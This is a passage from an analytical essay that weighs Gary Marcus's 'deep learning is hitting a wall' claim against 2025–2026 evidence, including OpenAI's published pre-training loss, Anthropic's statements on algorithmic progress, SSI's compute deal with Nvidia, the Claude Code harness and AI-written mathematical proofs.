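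He gave little reason to believe that schedule. *Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a critical commentary on the interview, points out that he admits nobody knows how to build such a system and yet predicts when it will arrive. It sets his secrecy beside the first line of SSI's website, "Superintelligence is within reach". The criticism is fair, because Sutskever's only public argument is that people learn this way, so it must be possible, and showing that something is possible doesn't show how long it will take. The same criticism makes his remark weaker support for Marcus, because a person who cannot say what the solution is may also be mistaken about which approaches will fail to reach it.

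The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz granted the weakness but did not treat it as decisive. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, he discussed the story of the gifted student who hardly needs to practice, and wrote that models have, if anything, "anti-it", but that "They make it up on volume." A company can have its model practice on far more problems than any student will see, and pay for the extra compute.

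## What results since November 2025 show

"Hitting a wall" can mean that progress stops, that scaling alone will not reach AGI, or that AI needs symbolic parts. Marcus never quite predicted a halt, since he wrote of diminishing returns in his 2022 essay, but most readers take "wall" to mean one. Disproving one of these claims does not necessarily disprove the others, so the past year's results need to be sorted by the claim they test.

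### Alexander's objection of 2022

In 2022 Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that newer versions of GPT had quickly overcome most of the failures Marcus had listed for older ones. Marcus granted that the newer models were probably more likely to answer any given question correctly, but he saw no sign that they had gained the cognitive model of the world he thought they lacked. He offered to bet that he and Ernest Davis would find plenty of reasoning failures within a day of getting access to GPT-4, and Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed.

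Marcus and Alexander mainly disagreed about what such failures prove. GPT-2 had about 1 billion parameters and GPT-3 about 100 billion. Alexander used 100 trillion for the human brain, a figure he called irresponsible. He argued that GPT-3's poor reasoning hardly shows that a brain-sized network would fail, because GPT-3 is a thousand times smaller than a brain and already reasons better than GPT-2, which is a hundred times smaller still. He also put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who got 73% right compared with GPT-3's 63%, and asked whether she had a world model.

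Alexander gave a 66% chance that AGI would descend from GPT-3's kind of deep learning without a deliberate shift to the neurosymbolic systems Marcus wanted. He gave only a 40% chance that it would arrive without any further paradigm shift. So even this critic thought it slightly more likely than not that scaling alone would fall short, which is close to what Sutskever said three years later.

Alexander's objection works well against any particular failure on Marcus's lists. Marcus's reply is harder to test, because it could still be right however many failures the companies fix. Alexander complained that Marcus could not name a kind of reasoning problem that these models would never solve.

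### Progress after the interview

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025, the day before Patel's interview came out. Programmers now date a jump in coding ability to that month. Simon Willison (2026), in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months*, recalled that he had not relied on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, because he had to correct it too often. With Opus 4.5, it generally got things right by default. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 models improved the company's own agent, Codex, in much the same way. Sutskever's example of a model that keeps swapping one bug for another was already becoming outdated when the interview came out.

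In January, Willison (2026) said the new models were only incrementally better, but that this was enough to cross "an invisible capability line". He has since counted two more jumps, one in the summer of 2026 and one in the autumn. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, quotes both Willison and Adam Tornhill, who wrote his last code by hand in late 2025 after almost four decades of programming. Willison and Tornhill are enthusiasts describing their own work, so their accounts are weaker evidence than a controlled measurement.

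The results in mathematics depend much less on anyone's impressions. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, as Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The question had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities computed from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas are the same except that the determinant subtracts some terms where the permanent adds them all. The determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the grid, and the proofs establish that the permanent cannot. Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers, followed the same month.

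Marcus's prediction of a wall was wrong if it meant that progress would stop. There is no obvious slowdown coming either. Anthropic's charts include an unreleased model from November 2026 that scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

Whether returns are diminishing is a separate question, because it depends on how much each extra unit of compute improves a model. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index, which combines many benchmarks, had risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Scores could rise faster despite diminishing returns if companies spent much more or found better methods.

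### The plateau in pre-training, and its end

Outsiders could only guess at the state of pre-training until 22 November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist published the log-perplexity of the company's models before any reinforcement learning (Pachocki, 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Log-perplexity is another name for the cross-entropy loss in the 2020 scaling law, so lower is better. OpenAI measured it on a fixed sample of its own code kept out of training.

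On OpenAI's perplexity measure, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Scores then barely changed for almost three years. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4. He concluded that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training and reasoning models.

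Log-perplexity began falling much faster in 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), a post for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data, with a break in February. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year before the break and 0.156 per year after it, roughly seven times as fast. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Going from 0.91 to 0.76 raises the probability a model gives the correct next token from about 40% to 47%, on a geometric average. This seemingly modest gain accompanied a very large change in what the models could do.

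The plateau that Reuters reported in 2024, citing Sutskever, was real, at least at OpenAI, and Marcus was right to take the reports seriously. But it ended about three months after the "age of research" interview, without anyone abandoning neural networks.

The size of the turn is less certain. Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens, which can shift the figures. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that METR found no matching acceleration in measures of capability.

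gw, a pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, offers the most ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform* (2026). gw suggests, without claiming certainty, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once, and then increased the size of its training runs. If this is right, the plateau came partly from a failure to scale, so it is poor evidence about what scaling can do.

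### More compute or better methods?

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki on 4 December 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that recent growth in capabilities had been dominated by algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get a better model from the same compute. Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations, which was less than outsiders had generally guessed. By the usual approximation, 10^26 operations would be enough to pre-train a network of 500 billion parameters on about 33 trillion tokens.

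*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures Kaplan used to show how much can change without better pre-training. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's index.

| OpenAI model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |

GPT-4.5, OpenAI's attempt at a larger model, improved on GPT-4o by 10 points. Reasoning models, which OpenAI trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, improved on GPT-4o by up to 22 points with almost no change in loss. Scaling the old recipe kept helping, but a new one helped more, which fits Sutskever's correction on X rather well. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic did not evaluate all the models under the same settings.

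Marcus can say that the old method was not enough. But reinforcement learning used a lot of compute and left the network's architecture largely unchanged. Under a literal reading of his own definition of pure scaling, reinforcement learning was closer to scaling than to the change he wanted.

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary widely. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods alone would match a hundredfold increase in compute after about two and a half years. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold a year, based on the falling price of running models after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16-fold to 60-fold a year, but for matching abilities that another model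 has already reached, which is easier than reaching them first.

Google gives more of the credit to compute. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind's internal capability index had risen steadily until Gemini 4 Argon beat the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called having enough compute to stay at the frontier non-negotiable and said that the company's cloud business was giving up short-term revenue to provide it. 龙玥's *谷歌CEO最新访谈* reports that he also thought some scarcity was good for researchers because it pushed them toward more efficient algorithms.

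These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Kaplan still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to find out which methods work. The figure of 10^26 operations for a final training run excludes the compute used in earlier experiments. Some leaps may also have come from larger models. Mythos, Anthropic's strongest model of spring 2026, cost about five times as much to use, which led Todd to suggest in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Anthropic had scaled it up unusually far. Kaplan's statement covers only most of the year's models, so Mythos could be an exception.

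Researchers also disagree about why Anthropic sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on evidence that Anthropic mostly redacted before publication. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's help with research probably explained most of the increase. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have got large-scale reinforcement learning to work a year after OpenAI, which had a similar doubling in 2024 when reasoning models arrived. Both explanations give research a large role, as Sutskever did, and neither involves symbolic AI.

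### SSI buys a bigger computer

Sutskever's own company turned to scaling eight months after the interview. SSI expected its 27 July 2026 deal with Nvidia to increase its compute tenfold within 12 months. The company explained, "We reached the point where our research is worth scaling", and Sutskever commented, "Time to scale that SSI" (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Nvidia invested after seeing some of SSI's secret research, and Bloomberg put the deal at several billion dollars, according to SiliconANGLE.

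Sutskever had already told Patel that the best systems would need much more compute, so this isn't a reversal. He objected to scaling as a substitute for ideas. By his account, SSI used a fairly small computer to look for an idea, found one, and now wants to see what it does with a large one. If other laboratories work the same way, research and scaling are phases of a single project, and it is misleading to divide the history of AI into ages of research and ages of scaling.

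The deal does little to support Marcus's claim. SSI cofounder Daniel Levy responded to it by saying that deep learning happens when a small team "operates a big computer". Nvidia's confidence is some evidence that the research is promising, though Nvidia also sells the computers. SSI had no product or revenue when it announced the deal, and the public still had no way to judge Sutskever's claim to have a better principle.

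### Is Claude Code neurosymbolic?

Marcus explains the jump in coding differently. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he gives that title to Claude Code and argues that it succeeded "because it is neurosymbolic", not because of scaling. His evidence comes from its leaked source code. At its center he found a 3,167-line file, largely one big IF-THEN conditional with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, inside a deterministic loop. He wrote that John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of symbolic AI, would have recognized it at once. In his view, Anthropic had taken the approach he had been urging on the field for 25 years.

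This also changes Marcus's 2022 claim about a wall. His essay's title was about deep learning, but he now stresses that Claude Code's success does not count against him because it is neither a pure LLM nor pure deep learning. At the 2026 Bug Bash conference, he similarly argued that pure LLMs would not reach AGI and that companies were quietly adopting symbolic methods while still promoting scaling in public, according to Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson*. He expected the remaining breakthroughs, such as better world models, to take at least a decade, a minimum that falls within Sutskever's range of 5 to 20 years.

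The file Marcus describes is part of a harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, runs its code and controls its steps. Programmers have always written IF-THEN conditions, and code with so many branches and levels is usually hard to maintain. Marcus admits in a footnote that the symbolic part is "a mess". In 2018 he asked for something quite different, namely variables and rules that a system could use to represent abstractions and reason about them. A sympathetic reader commented under his post that simple string matching had surrounded GPT-3 too. If string matching is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, then the products he was criticizing in 2022 were also neurosymbolic.

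Marcus partly answers this in his post. He also counts OpenAI's Code Interpreter as neurosymbolic, arguing that a model that calls code relies on symbolic AI for an important part of the work. This argument has some merit. A failed test gives a model information it could not reliably have predicted, and Lean checks proofs using the kind of explicit logic Marcus admires. He could fairly cite the Lean versions of the VP ≠ VNP proofs as an example of neural networks and symbolic AI working together. But a neural network had to find the proofs, which Lean only checked.

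The timing counts against Marcus's account of Claude Code. Claude Code was nine months old when Opus 4.5 appeared, and Willison had already tried it and found it unreliable. Willison's *2026 in LLMs (so far)* (2026) describes how new models took existing harnesses from frequent mistakes to daily use. This happened in the same month with two harnesses from two companies, so a lucky change to the harness code is an unlikely cause.

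This was not a controlled experiment, since both companies keep updating their harnesses and may train their models to use them. Fowler credits Opus 4.5 "coupled with the Claude Code harness", and the model could not have edited a file without a harness. A fairer test of Marcus's claim would keep one model fixed and compare harnesses with more and less symbolic code. Still, the harness alone had not been enough, and the November change was to the neural network. The timing doesn't prove the case for scaling either, because Anthropic may have improved that network through better training rather than more compute.

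Pachocki holds nearly the opposite view to Marcus. He wrote that the methods in modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the credit more evenly. In his account, pre-training gives a model knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the harness lets the model apply it. His view seems closer to what programmers saw, and it leaves symbolic code with a useful but supporting role.

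### Open-ended work and the trillion dollars

Marcus's better prediction came in February 2025, when he doubted that the gains in mathematics and coding would carry over to open-ended problems. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones, though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The gap is roughly what one would expect if Sutskever was right that models generalize poorly and companies were compensating by training them on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

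Models have still improved at open-ended tasks. In September 2026 Willison was reassuring audiences that only people could design a fun game. Weeks later he told Claude Opus 5.5 to make his strategy game much more fun. It spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing the game, and he found the result deeply entertaining. This is one man's taste, but a simple test can't score how fun a game is.

The economic figures do not yet show whether the trillion dollars was well spent. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter, about 93% of it from data centers, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). At that rate, its data-center customers would spend another trillion in a little over two years. But Nvidia's revenue is largely money that AI companies spend, so it is weak evidence of what they earn. Radar Digital has reported stagnant revenue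 at OpenAI and a forecast that it would burn $45 billion in cash. Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for the third quarter show that US output per hour rose 2.1% over the year, at the low end of its recent range. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Marcus can cite all of this as evidence of a poor return so far. It is much harder to argue that the money was wasted, because the same spending helped pay for the coding agents and the proofs.
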